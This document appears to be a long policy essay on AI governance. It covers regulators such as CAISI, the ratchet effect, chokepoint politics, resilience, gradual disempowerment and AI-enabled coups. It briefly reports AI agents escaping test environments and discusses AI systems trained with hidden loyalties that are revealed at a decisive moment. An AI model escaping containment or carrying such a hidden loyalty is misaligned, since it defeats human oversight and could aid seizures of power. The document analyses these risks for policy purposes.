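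Bostrom's argument about timing is more useful for AI. Governments that wait until a danger is plain may act too late, because a surveillance system would take many years to build and the warning might come only hours or days ahead. Even a plain danger may not be enough to make them act. The superpowers feared nuclear annihilation for decades and agreed only to limited disarmament. Bostrom therefore considers building the system early and leaving it mostly switched off, though he admits that this risks "turnkey totalitarianism". To reduce the risk, he suggests requiring several independent bodies to consent before the system runs and letting officials see only what they need. He also argues that a careful project begun in calm times could forestall a worse one begun in a crisis. The consent rule looks like the weakest part, because an emergency that led a government to switch the system on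 would also put pressure on every body that could refuse.

Overseeing AI companies requires far less than this while only a few of them can build the most capable models. Bostrom notes that a dangerous technology may at first need specialised equipment, and that screening the staff of a few labs could gain several years. For AI, officials would have to watch a small number of companies and data centres, and could leave everyone else alone. If dangerous abilities spread to models that anyone can run at home, officials would again face the harder problem of monitoring everyone.

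### Building capacity before it is needed

Winter and Bullock (2026), of the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, argue in *Radical Optionality* that governments should hold off on heavy regulation of AI for now, but quickly acquire the information, staff and legal authority to regulate it well later. They start from four assumptions: AI that changes society as much as the Industrial Revolution did might arrive within ten years; nobody knows what it will be able to do; governments will inevitably have to oversee a technology with such military uses; and the institutions to do this take years to build.

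The word "radical" refers mainly to money. Winter and Bullock want governments to spend almost without limit on preparation, and argue that even a measure with a 95 percent chance of being useless would be worth its price. That reasoning gives no way to rank one measure against another, and it would equally justify lavish spending on auditors and courts. It also works only if failed measures do little harm.

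Winter and Bullock try to choose measures of that kind. They want companies to report sensitive findings to the government and publish the rest, and they want legal protection for employees who report dangers. They also propose more testing, more hiring and better protection of model weights against theft. These burdens can be light. They estimate that a reporting rule proposed by the Biden administration would have meant about five companies each sending one email every few months.

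They would also let agencies, rather than legislatures, define which models count as frontier models. A California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024 covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek had built a leading reasoning model on a base model whose final training run apparently cost under $6 million. An agency could have updated the definition much faster than the legislature. Winter and Bullock concede that people generally see agencies as less accountable, but they accept the trade-off as long as elected officials limit the agencies' powers and supervise them.

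Winter and Bullock defend waiting on the grounds that governments predict technology badly and that rules are hard to undo, though people who want strict licensing now would say that waiting is also a gamble. The personal computer, for instance, made the 1992 American law on home audio recording nearly obsolete as soon as Congress passed it. The following summer, their own institute moved towards firmer rules after several developers disclosed that AI agents had escaped their test environments. Mackenzie Arnold, its director of American policy, called voluntary reports insufficient, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *LawAI Partners With CSIS Wadhwani AI Center* (2026). Arnold wanted mandatory incident reports and a power to investigate in place before the next major incident.

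### Hammond's knife edge

In *AI and Leviathan* (2023), essays published by the Foundation for American Innovation, the economist Samuel Hammond describes what might happen if governments do not prepare for AI. He begins by imagining cheap glasses that let everyone see through walls and clothes. People could get used to nakedness, put lead in their walls and underwear, or let the state inspect everyone's glasses. Hammond thinks AI is already close to such glasses, since it can work out the position of people in a room from how they disturb a WiFi signal. He sees liberal democracy as precariously balanced between an "AI Leviathan" that watches everyone and a state that collapses because its institutions cannot adapt.

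The second part of *AI and Leviathan* follows Acemoglu and Robinson in holding that liberty depends on a capable state, and predicts that AI will weaken liberal governments relative to the rest of society. Companies adopt AI faster than governments, and constitutions limit only what governments may do with it. If there were a near-perfect lie detector, for example, the Fifth Amendment would still protect an accused person from self-incrimination, but an employer could secretly film the same person's face and run the test. This would be domination in Pettit's sense, with a private company as the despot.

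The third part of *AI and Leviathan* extends this to the 2040s. In its scenario, agencies lose track of the economy, AI-written lawsuits swamp the courts, and private cities scan every car at the gate. Hammond's precedent is New York, where taxis' share of trips fell from about 90 percent to 10 percent in five years as Uber and its rivals took over. But that shift hurt the taxi commission and the taxi trade, while the city kept its police, taxes and courts. Events have also differed from his timeline so far. He expected Washington to have taken steps to regulate frontier developers by about 2031, but the Commerce Department shut off two models in June 2026.

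*AGI, governments, and free societies* (Justin Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) describes two dangers. A state may become despotic through surveillance (the despotic Leviathan), or lose its legitimacy to private groups that use AI better than it does (the absent Leviathan).

### What the overseers had in 2026

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is the American body that tests frontier models. It examines unreleased models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft and xAI, according to Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?*. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that Congress gave it $10 million for fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts the total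 at about $15 million by adding half of a two-year, $10 million government loan. NIST's *Budget Updates and Discussion* (2026) uses a base of $11 million and proposes $28 million for fiscal 2027. Representative Jay Obernolte, who is sponsoring a bill to establish CAISI in law, thinks it will eventually need about $100 million a year.

Britain spends much more on its AI Security Institute. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) puts the institute's budget at about eight times CAISI's $10 million, and Transformer puts it at almost six times a CAISI budget of $15 million, so both imply $80 million to $90 million. DSIT, its parent ministry, reports in its accounts for 2025–26 that the institute has over 100 technical staff, has tested more than 30 models and has access agreements with the major frontier developers. Transformer also reports that the institute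 has more than three times CAISI's staff, which suggests that CAISI has a few dozen people.

The Information reported that OpenAI spent $6.7 billion on research and development in the first half of 2025. At that rate, the company spent the equivalent of CAISI's annual appropriation about every six and a half hours, and of the British institute's budget in a little over two days. The comparison is crude, because most of that money went on building models, and a tester does not need to match it. But testing well is expensive too. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) reports the British institute's warning in July 2026 that low-budget evaluations can understate a model's hacking ability. An AI agent with a larger computing budget can try more lines of attack, so a tester who stops early may wrongly report that a model lacks an ability.

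The difference in funding seems to affect results. According to Transformer, OpenAI's published safety document for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that the British institute found, but none that CAISI found. This may partly reflect what each body chose to pass on or publish. A lack of talent is an unlikely explanation, since Transformer also reported that CAISI has some of the best technical people in Washington.

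Neither body can compel a developer to hand over a model, so Anthropic could reportedly keep its latest one from the British institute. The European Union has the legal powers but struggles to fill posts. In 2025 the Commission counted more than 125 staff in the whole AI Office, including lawyers, economists and assistants. The office promotes European AI as well as regulating it. Winter and Bullock blame the unfilled posts on slow recruitment and political pressure to balance nationalities.

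Governments everywhere struggle to match private pay. The ordinary US federal pay scale is capped at just under $200,000 a year, and Winter and Bullock note that private packages can exceed government salaries by orders of magnitude. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told Congress that the experts CAISI needs could easily earn more elsewhere, and suggested recruiting them for "tours of duty".

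CAISI has also had trouble keeping its leaders. In April 2026 the White House removed its new director, Collin Burns, four days into the job. Officials had realised that he used to work for Anthropic, according to a Washington Post report cited in MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months. In November the center still had no permanent head, and the director of NIST was also running it.

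### How a weak regulator fails the public

The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often come to control their regulators. A company follows each decision closely because it has a great deal at stake, while each member of the public has too little at stake to pay much attention. Economists call this regulatory capture. It does not require bribery, because an agency that lacks its own experts and data has to rely on the company's and gradually comes to see the product as the company does.

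The transportation committee of the US House of Representatives documented such a case in its 2020 report on the Boeing 737 MAX. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which could not check every part of a new aircraft itself, let Boeing employees do much of the certification on its behalf. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when new flight-control software activated by mistake, a delay the company considered catastrophic. Some of the employees acting for the FAA knew about this and did not tell the agency. The software later contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people. The committee also found that FAA managers had sided with Boeing against their own engineers on other safety questions. The FAA had the legal power to ground the plane, but it did not know what Boeing had not told it.

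AI regulators depend on developers for access to models, for much of what they know about those models, and for recruits. The British government has made hiring researchers from frontier labs a performance target for its institute. This is sensible if it wants testers who understand the models, but these researchers also have friends, and perhaps future jobs, at the companies they test. Higher public salaries would help by making it easier for them to stay at the institute.

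A weak agency can also lose influence to people with better access to those in power. CAISI appears to have tested Anthropic's model days before the June order, and its director reportedly received a briefing on what the model could do. According to Transformer, the decision came out of a struggle between presidential advisers, cabinet members and several business leaders, and CAISI's tests seem to have had little influence. This falls short of capture in Stigler's sense, since there is no evidence that any one company got the outcome it wanted. The public had no part in the struggle and could not read the test results.

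That month the administration also stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments. Senator Ted Budd (2026) wrote to the White House about the reports of this on 26 June. The same day, a commentator in the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued that the administration did not seem to know what standards would make it comfortable with the broad release of a model like Mythos. Without such standards, a developer has to guess what will please officials, and a committee that wants to judge the officials' decision has nothing to measure it against.

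More money would make CAISI less dependent on the companies, but it would not have protected Burns from the White House. That would require legal protection for the center's director and its reports.

### Can the same capacity serve other ends?

The usual objection is that governments keep the powers they build and find new uses for them. Hammond points out that officials kept the airport security and surveillance they introduced after the September 2001 attacks and turned some of it on domestic threats, an instance of the ratchet effect. A testing institute set up to protect the public from hackers might likewise end up finding weapons for intelligence agencies.

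Winter and Bullock leave emergency powers off their list of recommendations because governments could abuse them. They cite the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, in which officials appeared to be punishing a company with powers meant for foreign adversaries, although a government might need those same powers in a real emergency. They also suggest barring officials from using AI systems that would carry out illegal orders. They recommend measures such as testers and whistleblower protection, which they think are hard to use against citizens.

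This answer holds for testers, because an engineer who measures whether a model can break into a bank's computers cannot arrest anybody. It does not hold for a network of cameras worn round people's necks, which would work just as well against dissidents as against bomb-makers. Keeping the testers weak does not prevent abuse either. The Commerce Department already had the power to shut off Anthropic's models in June. A stronger CAISI would not have added to that power, and might have made it harder to use without evidence.

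The answer is less convincing if the testers work only for the president. Two former officials told the Associated Press that by November the White House had asked CAISI's officials to report informally to a White House office. Some people hope this will bring the center more attention and money, while critics fear it will mute findings that embarrass the government or the industry. The extra $17 million that NIST wants for CAISI would buy better tests in either case, but the public would learn the results only if officials let the center publish again.

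## The view that new oversight powers will outgrow their checks

People who argue for restraint can accept that today's testers are honest and that some AI models are dangerous, and still worry about what will happen to the testers' powers over several decades. A government that takes a power in an emergency usually keeps part of it and adds more in the next emergency, and eventually somebody wins office whom nobody would have trusted with that power at the start.

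### How the ratchet works

The economic historian Robert Higgs gave the best-known account of the ratchet effect in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987, reissued in 2012). He cares more about authority than about spending. In his terms, hiring more soldiers at the market wage makes a government bigger, but drafting them makes it "Big Government" because it now makes decisions that people used to make for themselves.

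In an earlier article, *Crisis, bigger government, and ideological change* (1985), Higgs divides a crisis episode into stages. Government grows at its ordinary rate, expands suddenly when the crisis comes, stays large while the crisis lasts, shrinks afterwards, and then resumes ordinary growth. The ratchet is the claim that government, which was growing anyway, does not shrink back to the size it would have reached on its old trend. The gap also has to last, because otherwise the crisis was only a passing disturbance.

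Higgs argues that emergencies do not make new authority technically necessary. A government at war could try to buy what it needs with higher taxes. But taxes show people what the war costs, and support falls as they see the cost rise. Conscription and price controls hide much of that cost, because drafted soldiers bear part of it through low wages. People also demand quick action in an emergency, and few outsiders know enough to dispute what officials propose, so officials are freer than usual to do what they prefer.

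Interests explain part of what happens next. Agencies and the groups they serve resist cuts, and the agencies employ many of the experts who could say whether the cuts would do harm. Higgs thinks interests are not the whole explanation, because judges and voters change their minds too. He gives more weight to what people learn. Officials get better at running the controls and make them less irritating, while nobody learns how a free market would have coped. The public notices that the worst warnings did not come true, since elections continued while the government rationed rubber. Some people also come to enjoy governing. In the Independent Institute's *Underappreciated Aspects of the Ratchet Effect*, Higgs quotes a biographer of Henry Stimson, the American secretary of war from 1940 to 1945, who thought wartime service gave a generation "a taste for power, as opposed to business success".

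A crisis does not always have this effect. American unemployment reached 18 percent in the depression of the 1890s, but President Grover Cleveland refused federal relief. He believed the Constitution left relief to local governments and charities, and his side won. The economist Christopher Coyne, in the Mercatus Center's *The Research Program of Robert Higgs*, describes the ratchet as depending on beliefs and also shaping them. Each crisis can therefore make the next expansion easier.

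The economist Bryan Caplan accepted Higgs's story for over a decade, until he read an objection by Tyler Cowen, which he quotes on the economics website Econlib (2014). Sweden stayed out of both world wars and had a mild depression, yet it ended up with one of the largest governments in the rich world. Figures that Higgs reproduces in an Econlib encyclopedia article partly support both sides. Between 1913 and 1920, public spending rose from 12.7 to 26.2 percent of output in Britain, but only from 10.4 to 10.9 percent in Sweden. By 1996 it was 43 percent in Britain and 64.1 percent in Sweden. War seems to explain the sudden jumps, but, as Higgs accepts, other forces must explain much of the long-run growth.

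AI oversight fits Higgs's theory of hidden costs well. When officials delay a model for a month, its developer and customers bear a cost that appears in no budget. Voters could see an agency that costs $10 million a year and miss controls that cost the economy billions. In *Locked Down*, the policy writer Anton Leicht sees something like a ratchet in the American measures of 2026, such as limits on access to frontier models and a larger role for intelligence agencies. He describes them as "mad executive scrambles" without malice. Officials often half-reverse them, he writes, "but something usually sticks".

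### The worst future holder

In 2013 Edward Snowden, who had revealed the mass surveillance run by America's National Security Agency (NSA), warned of "turnkey tyranny", a system that an oppressive government could switch on. Bostrom uses nearly the same phrase for the risk in his own proposal. The argument is that a power outlasts the people who asked for it, so legislators should judge it by the worst person likely to hold it. Suppose each new government has a 5 percent chance of being willing to use a power against its critics. If those chances are independent, there is about a 40 percent chance that at least one of the next ten governments will be willing to do so. A law that expires after one government keeps the risk at 5 percent, provided legislators don't renew it out of habit.

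On its own, this reasoning would also be a case against armies and tax offices. The case against a new power has to rest only on the harm that a bad ruler could not do without it. A testing institute adds little to a ruler's existing power over AI companies, while the right to decide which companies may train a model adds much more.

Caplan studied the worst case in "The totalitarian threat", a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). He asks why the most brutal regimes of the twentieth century ended. The Nazis fell only to a foreign army, while Stalin and Mao ruled until they died. Stalin's and Mao's regimes were very secure even while millions starved, so economic failure does not explain why they ended. Caplan attributes it to succession, as later leaders were unwilling to keep sacrificing lives and wealth, partly because they could see that people in freer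 countries were richer and happier.

Technology could remove this weakness. Caplan expects better surveillance of the public to matter less than Orwell's readers might think, since the later Soviet Union kept its people afraid by jailing a few thousand dissidents a year. He worries more about tools that could find doubters inside the ruling party, such as brain scans or genetic tests, and about drugs that would let a dictator live for centuries. He mentions AI only in a footnote, but software that searched every official's messages for signs of doubt would serve the same purpose as a brain scan.

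Caplan estimates a 5 percent chance that a totalitarian world government will arise in the next thousand years and then last for another thousand. If genetic screening for personality becomes cheap, he puts the chance at 3 percent where parents are free to choose and 10 percent under extensive government regulation. He puts it at 0.1 percent if the number of independent countries does not fall, and 25 percent if only one country is left. He admits that these are guesses, but they differ about threefold depending on who controls the technology and 250-fold depending on whether other countries exist. By this reasoning, a national AI regulator is a much smaller danger than the strong global governance that Bostrom considers.

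Bostrom suggested to Caplan that a democratic world government might protect people better than the present system. Caplan replied that any world government would probably begin as a democracy, but that he feared what it might become. For technology, he recommends "freedom for individuals combined with heavy scrutiny for government".

Some American critics of AI regulation already warn of authoritarianism. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban artificial superintelligence. Adam Thierer and Nicholas Thielman, in R Street Institute's *The Sanders-Casar “Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act” is AI Authoritarianism* (2026), objected that the bill envisions comprehensive government control over AI and advanced computing.

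### The chokepoint state

The executive order President Trump signed on 2 June 2026 contains no such controls, since developers take part voluntarily. But Just Security's legal essay *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* (2026) finds a danger in it.

Under the order, the NSA uses a classified test to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer who takes part gives the government up to 30 days with such a model before releasing it to "trusted partners", whom the developer and officials choose together. The order does not define a trusted partner. It also sets no deadline for public release, so a developer and the government could limit a model to trusted partners indefinitely. Press reports of a 30-day review before public release therefore misread the text, according to Just Security.

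The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman use "chokepoint effect" for a state's ability to cut others off from a crucial point in a financial or information network. The essay extends the idea to domestic government, where officials control a few such points and use them to reward allies, punish enemies and set rules. Large AI companies have reasons to cooperate. They have invested billions and want protection from competitors, and the label "trusted partner" gives them some of the state's authority. Under the order, the Treasury and other agencies are to design the framework with AI developers, and no other group has a stated role. The law firm A&O Shearman quickly advised companies to approach the agencies and position themselves for designation. Higgs found a similar alliance in both world wars. Some business leaders profited from government restrictions on competition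 in World War I, and a hundred firms received two-thirds of the war business in World War II.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, worried more about the companies left outside. Its analyst Juan Londono said that letting officials help choose the partners could lead to "potential weaponization" against any company in conflict with the administration, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department issued its directive against Anthropic, which was then suing the Pentagon. Anthropic was the sort of company Londono had said was at risk, but the officials' motive is in dispute, and they acted under export controls, not the new order.

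Other analysts thought the order too weak. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* took it as proof that people who want faster AI development still dominate policy. The Foundation for American Innovation's *America's Defenders Need an AI Fast Lane* welcomed early access as a way to protect critical infrastructure, but regretted that the White House had cut the window from 90 days to 30. This criticism and the fear of overreach can both be correct, because the order imposes few duties but leaves officials great discretion. Officials later approved a list of organisations for Mythos 5. The public regained access to Fable 5 after 18 days, so that model was not limited indefinitely to a private circle, as some had feared.

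A lack of formal rules does not guarantee restraint either. In spring 2026, before any order existed, the White House refused to let Anthropic give an earlier Mythos model to more companies, and Anthropic obeyed. *The AI Ad-Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, cites the policy analyst Neil Chilson's warning that informal decisions like this can be worse than formal regulation because they favour insiders. Like Bostrom, Mowshowitz expects an unprepared government to improvise something worse in a crisis, which is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to limit the state simply by not legislating.

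Londono does want limited legislation. In *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* (2026), he argues that officials' own power to punish AI companies has few clear limits, and that setting some is as urgent as regulating the companies. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (2026), he explains that he could support a federal law on frontier AI if it replaced the states' separate laws. After the midterm elections, he thought such a law had a chance. *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (2026) argues that the threat of a presidential veto could push a Congress that favors heavy regulation towards something lighter.

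### Defence and resilience

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, would rather strengthen the people whom AI might harm. In his essay *My techno-optimism* (2023) he proposed "defensive acceleration", or d/acc, which means speeding up inventions that help defenders rather than attackers. His examples include air filtering and vaccines against epidemics, software mathematically proved to be secure, and Community Notes, which lets users of the social network X attach corrections to misleading posts. He thinks places that are easy to defend tend to govern themselves well, and cites mountainous Switzerland. Acemoglu and Robinson's comparison with Montenegro, which was also mountainous but stayed stateless for generations, suggests that good defences are not enough to produce good government.

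A government that followed Buterin would help pay for such tools and let anybody use them, and it would not concentrate AI development in a single laboratory, even an international one. But in *d/acc: one year later* (2025) he considered what to do if very powerful AI arrives before the defences are ready. He would start with legal liability for harm. If that proved too weak, he would want governments to be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two. Large AI chips would need new signatures every week from three international bodies to keep running. The same signatures would cover every chip, so the bodies could not switch off one company and spare another.

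Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, set out the agenda of a new research organisation called STABL. They expect AI to transform society, but at a pace that depends more on people and organisations than on the technology. They disagree with those who expect superintelligence to remove every obstacle, among whom they count critics of the AI industry who rely mainly on slowing it down. They also disagree with people who treat existing institutions as fixed. If clinical trials hold back new medicines, for instance, they want to know whether regulators could speed up trials, perhaps by replacing some tests with computer simulation.

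Kapoor and colleagues consider resilience, a society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it, the most neglected defence against AI risks. They advise governments to reform their institutions, strengthen their defences and measure AI progress carefully. They advise against relying on keeping capable models out of people's hands, since they expect such models to remain widely available. They also advise against banning useful applications just to preserve the status quo, and count resistance to self-driving cars as an example. In an earlier essay, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor warned that drastic measures against superintelligence would make things worse if AI turned out to be an ordinary technology.

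Governments have little practical guidance on resilience so far. Noema's *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade* complains that people discuss building and aligning AI in concrete detail and hardly discuss how to prepare society for it. The *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) is an attempt to fill the gap with a method for judging how vulnerable and resilient a country is. (Its "societal capacity" is the ability to cope with AI, not the ability to organise against a government.)

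### When one model can do great harm

Resilience works best against harms that are small enough to repair. If hackers break into one bank, it can restore its backups, and other banks can fix the same flaw. Resilience works less well if the first disaster kills many people. *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, an opinion article in Common Dreams, applies this point to legal remedies. Insurance, bonds and compensation funds work only if somebody can pay for the damage afterwards. No company could pay for a catastrophe, so the article calls for licensing, independent testing and the authority to stop a release. The same objection applies to Buterin's liability rules, and he in effect concedes it with his reserve plan to cut computing power.

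Kapoor and colleagues cite research which found that AI agents improve quickly on tasks where success is easy to check, and lag on open-ended work. Expert reviewers rejected the agents' research papers. These results are only partly reassuring. Success at breaking into a computer is easy to check, because the attacker either gets in or does not. The results are more reassuring about biological weapons, which require messy laboratory work.

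Building resilience also takes time, and someone has to give defenders that time. Anthropic's Mythos preview found thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers, as Tom's Hardware notes, and the company gave selected organisations early access through a programme called Project Glasswing. Their head start helped only because Anthropic kept the model from everyone else. A policy of defending first therefore still needs someone with the power to withhold a model.

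Caplan accepts that a small risk of totalitarianism would be the lesser evil if humanity really were doomed without decisive action. He adds that many supposedly intolerable problems turned out to be better than the cure. His concession supports a power to delay the few models that could cause mass harm, but not a power to choose every model's customers. Even a well-designed delay will sometimes miss its target because, as the *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* notes, tests before release predict real-world risk poorly. Leicht expects the dangers of today's frontier models to reach open models on ordinary computers eventually, so the value of a delay depends on how defenders use the time.

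### Who checks the companies

If officials are not allowed to decide who gets a dangerous model, its developer decides. A hospital that Anthropic leaves out of Glasswing cannot appeal to anybody. The hospital is under the company's power, in Pettit's sense of the term, even if the company treats it well. Advocates of restraint can answer that a customer can switch to a competitor, whereas leaving a state is much harder. That answer works as long as a competitor has a comparable model, but it does not help people who never chose a supplier, such as account holders at a bank that criminals hack with an AI model.

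Voluntary promises are another possible check. On 29 September 2026, six AI and chip companies signed a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities at the White House. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (2026), Londono calls it in many ways a positive step but thinks it leaves questions open. Common Dreams dismisses this kind of self-regulation as "tantamount today to no regulation". The commitment does not meet Bovens's definition of accountability, because it is not binding and companies face no penalty for breaking it.

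Higgs's history and the chokepoint argument suggest that state and corporate power can grow together, as officials and favoured companies strengthen each other. Refusing power to the state may leave the companies as strong as before, while giving officials wide discretion may make the largest ones stronger. The form of the state's power matters more than how much it has. A list of trusted partners lets officials quietly punish one company, which Buterin's weekly signatures would not allow. But the signatures would be too blunt for stopping just one dangerous model, and every company and customer would have a reason to fight their use.

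## The view that AI itself upsets the balance

The debate over how strong AI regulators should be is about powers that legislators grant, but some writers on AI expect the balance between state and public to shift even if legislators grant no new ones. Governments have always needed large numbers of people to work, pay taxes, fight and staff offices, and those people could stall or refuse. If machines can replace them, a refusal does the government much less harm.

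On 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. A crowd tried to block them, many soldiers moved slowly, and lawmakers got inside and voted to end martial law about two and a half hours after it was declared. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office the next April, it partly credited the vote to citizens who had resisted and to soldiers and police who had carried out their orders half-heartedly. Armed drones would carry out such orders without delay unless someone designed them to do otherwise.

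### Why rulers have needed people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of influence that keep a state working in people's interest. One is deliberate, such as voting. The other comes from the state's dependence on people. This second kind may matter more, but it is easy to overlook because every state so far has depended on people.

For example, a government funded by taxes on its citizens' earnings has reason to educate them and keep them healthy. If AI systems produce most of a country's output, the government has more reason to look after the companies that own those systems. A government also cannot treat people too badly if it recruits its police and soldiers from among them, and individual officers and soldiers can refuse an order. In the courts and ministries, human officials interpret the law and can soften it. If AI drafts and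 interprets laws, the laws may become so complicated that citizens need their own AI to argue about them.

Nobody has to plan any of this. A state that keeps people in jobs that machines do better may fall behind its rivals, and AI clerks do not take bribes or build up a following of their own. The early stages could look like good government, with less crime and petty corruption, better services and regular elections. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment, and they fear it could become absolute, with people losing basic freedoms and perhaps the means to live. The mechanism is more plausible than the endpoint, which would require governments, markets and culture all to drift in the same direction for a long time without anybody managing to reverse it.

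Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, make a similar argument from public budgets. In their account, powerful organisations care about ordinary people because people earn them money and can remove them from power. AI that replaces workers would take away the first reason and weaken the second. They also suggest watching for a shift in where governments get their revenue as a warning sign. In 2022 corporate taxes supplied 11.5 percent of revenue in the average member country of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Norway gets about 30 percent of its revenue from oil, and Saudi Arabia about 75 percent. The sign is useful but ambiguous, because Norway is one of the best-governed countries.

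An older theory of democracy also supports this view. In *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy* (2006), Acemoglu and Robinson argued that elites extend the vote when they fear revolt more than they fear what voters will do. Industry gave elites less reason to fear voters, because a car factory is harder to divide up than an estate and a manufacturer who dislikes voters' plans can build elsewhere. Factory owners also gained from public schools, which trained their workers. Meanwhile, revolt became a greater threat, because workers crowded into cities could organise and governments that wanted mass armies had to arm men who might turn against them.

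Full automation could undo each of these changes. Nobody could win concessions by going on strike or dodging the draft. If most people lived on welfare payments and a few owned the machines, voters would have strong reasons to demand redistribution, and the owners would gain nothing from a better-educated public. States have existed for about five thousand years, but democracy has been common for only about two hundred. This suggests that democracy depends on unusual conditions, though the evidence is weak because much else about the past two centuries is also new.

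### Seizing power without accomplices

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar consider a faster route in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Anyone who wants to seize a state has so far needed the help, or at least the silence, of many officers and officials, any of whom could betray the plan. A leader could avoid that problem by replacing them with AI systems that obey only him. Someone with access to the training of widely used AI systems could also give them a hidden loyalty that they would reveal only at the decisive moment. Or a small group could have sole use of AI far better than anyone else's at hacking, strategy or weapons design.

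This argument applies to the new oversight powers when they give the government sole use of a model. The 30 days of testing in the American executive order would do little to equip anyone for a coup. But if officials kept a very capable model from the public for a year while their own agencies used it, they would create the exclusive access that Davidson and his co-authors warn about. A rule barring the government from using a model it has blocked, except to test it, would remove much of this risk.

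Davidson and his co-authors recommend that developers train AI to refuse to help with coups, that outsiders check models for hidden loyalties, and that armies buy from more than one supplier. A military AI that refused unlawful orders would replace some of the soldiers' hesitation that helped the National Assembly. But someone would still have to decide which orders are unlawful, and whoever can retrain the system can change that decision.

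For now, some of that choice lies with companies. The Pentagon's contract talks with Anthropic broke down because the company would not let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. A supplier that sets such limits acts somewhat like a reluctant general, but a government can look for a more willing supplier.

### Watching everyone and enforcing everything

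Bullock and colleagues explain how AI could push a country towards either a despotic or an absent Leviathan. They start with legibility, the anthropologist James Scott's term for a state's ability to see what it governs. Governments can regulate only what they can measure, so they register births and require companies to keep accounts. AI would let governments analyse payments, messages and camera footage in real time.

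When watching becomes cheaper, officials can watch more people and enforce existing rules more strictly, up to what Bullock and colleagues call perfect enforcement, where even the smallest offence brings a penalty. In 2022 the American road safety regulator had Tesla recall its "Full Self-Driving" software because the cars rolled slowly through stop signs at empty junctions. Human drivers do this all the time, and Bullock and colleagues argue that the law forbids it partly so that police officers can decide when it matters. But the regulator can see rolling stops in each car's software, so it could demand a degree of obedience that human drivers would find draconian if it were demanded of them. Bullock and colleagues attribute the rolling stops to training on human driving data. In fact Tesla had programmed the cars to pass empty all-way stops at up to 5.6 miles an hour, but the point about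 enforcement does not depend on the cause.

Police discretion can be abused. An officer who ignores most rolling stops can use one as a pretext to pull over a driver he dislikes. Automatic enforcement would end that abuse, and it might also push voters to repeal outdated laws, which Bullock and colleagues count as a silver lining. But protest also relies on police discretion. Large demonstrations usually break some traffic or permit rule that the police choose to overlook, and a government that automatically fined everyone present could discourage future protests without banning them.

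Automated officials are the other source of despotic danger. In 2023 American agencies listed more than a thousand uses of AI, most of which sorted data or supported human decisions. More general systems could take over entire posts, with a few people supervising. This would bring gains, for example in tax audits. The American tax agency uses simple software to open audits of low-income working families who claim a certain tax credit, partly because their returns are simple enough for it. Better software could handle the complicated returns of the rich.

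But AI also makes it harder to hold anyone responsible. A supervisor who approves thousands of AI decisions a day may have a duty to explain them, as Bovens's definition requires, but be unable to do so. Bullock and colleagues also doubt that AI agents would reproduce the motives and loyalties of human officials. Some of those motives lead officials to leak documents or resign in protest, and the public learns about many abuses from such people.

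The absent Leviathan would come from private use of the same tools. AI could help people invent false identities or build financial structures that no tax inspector can follow, and billions of AI agents acting for their users could produce more activity than any agency could track. The shift from cash to electronic payments has already made the economy easier for governments to see, while cryptocurrencies have given criminals new ways to launder money. Bullock and colleagues describe a "legibility arms race" but do not predict who will win, so their analysis gives a country little help in judging which danger is closer.

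A government also has to act on what it sees. In one field evaluation, software looked for fraudulent firms on behalf of a tax department. It flagged firms that inspectors confirmed did not exist, but the department followed up late and inconsistently because it had no procedure for handling the warnings.

### Facial recognition and protest in China

The best evidence that AI strengthens rulers against protest comes from China. For *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues collected 9,267 reports of protests, demands and threats from 2014 to 2020. They combined these with contracts between facial-recognition companies and local police or other security agencies, which they found among nearly three million government purchasing contracts.

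When unrest in a prefecture, the level of government below the province, rose by one standard deviation, agencies' purchases there rose by 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. Purchases had hardly risen before the unrest. Some hidden local change might still have caused both, so the economists also estimated the effect using only the variation in unrest that came from local weather, such as thunder on days when people were protesting elsewhere in the country. This gave a larger effect, of 0.35 to 0.38.

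Measuring whether the purchases worked is harder, because police buy most where they expect trouble. Beraja and colleagues therefore compared how places responded to the kind of weather that tends to bring unrest. A one-standard-deviation increase in police facial recognition reduced the effect of such weather on unrest by about a quarter. Where agencies had also bought high-resolution cameras, the reduction was at least half, but cameras alone made no difference. AI bought by public bodies such as hospitals and schools also had no effect, which suggests that the result comes from policing rather than better-run local government.

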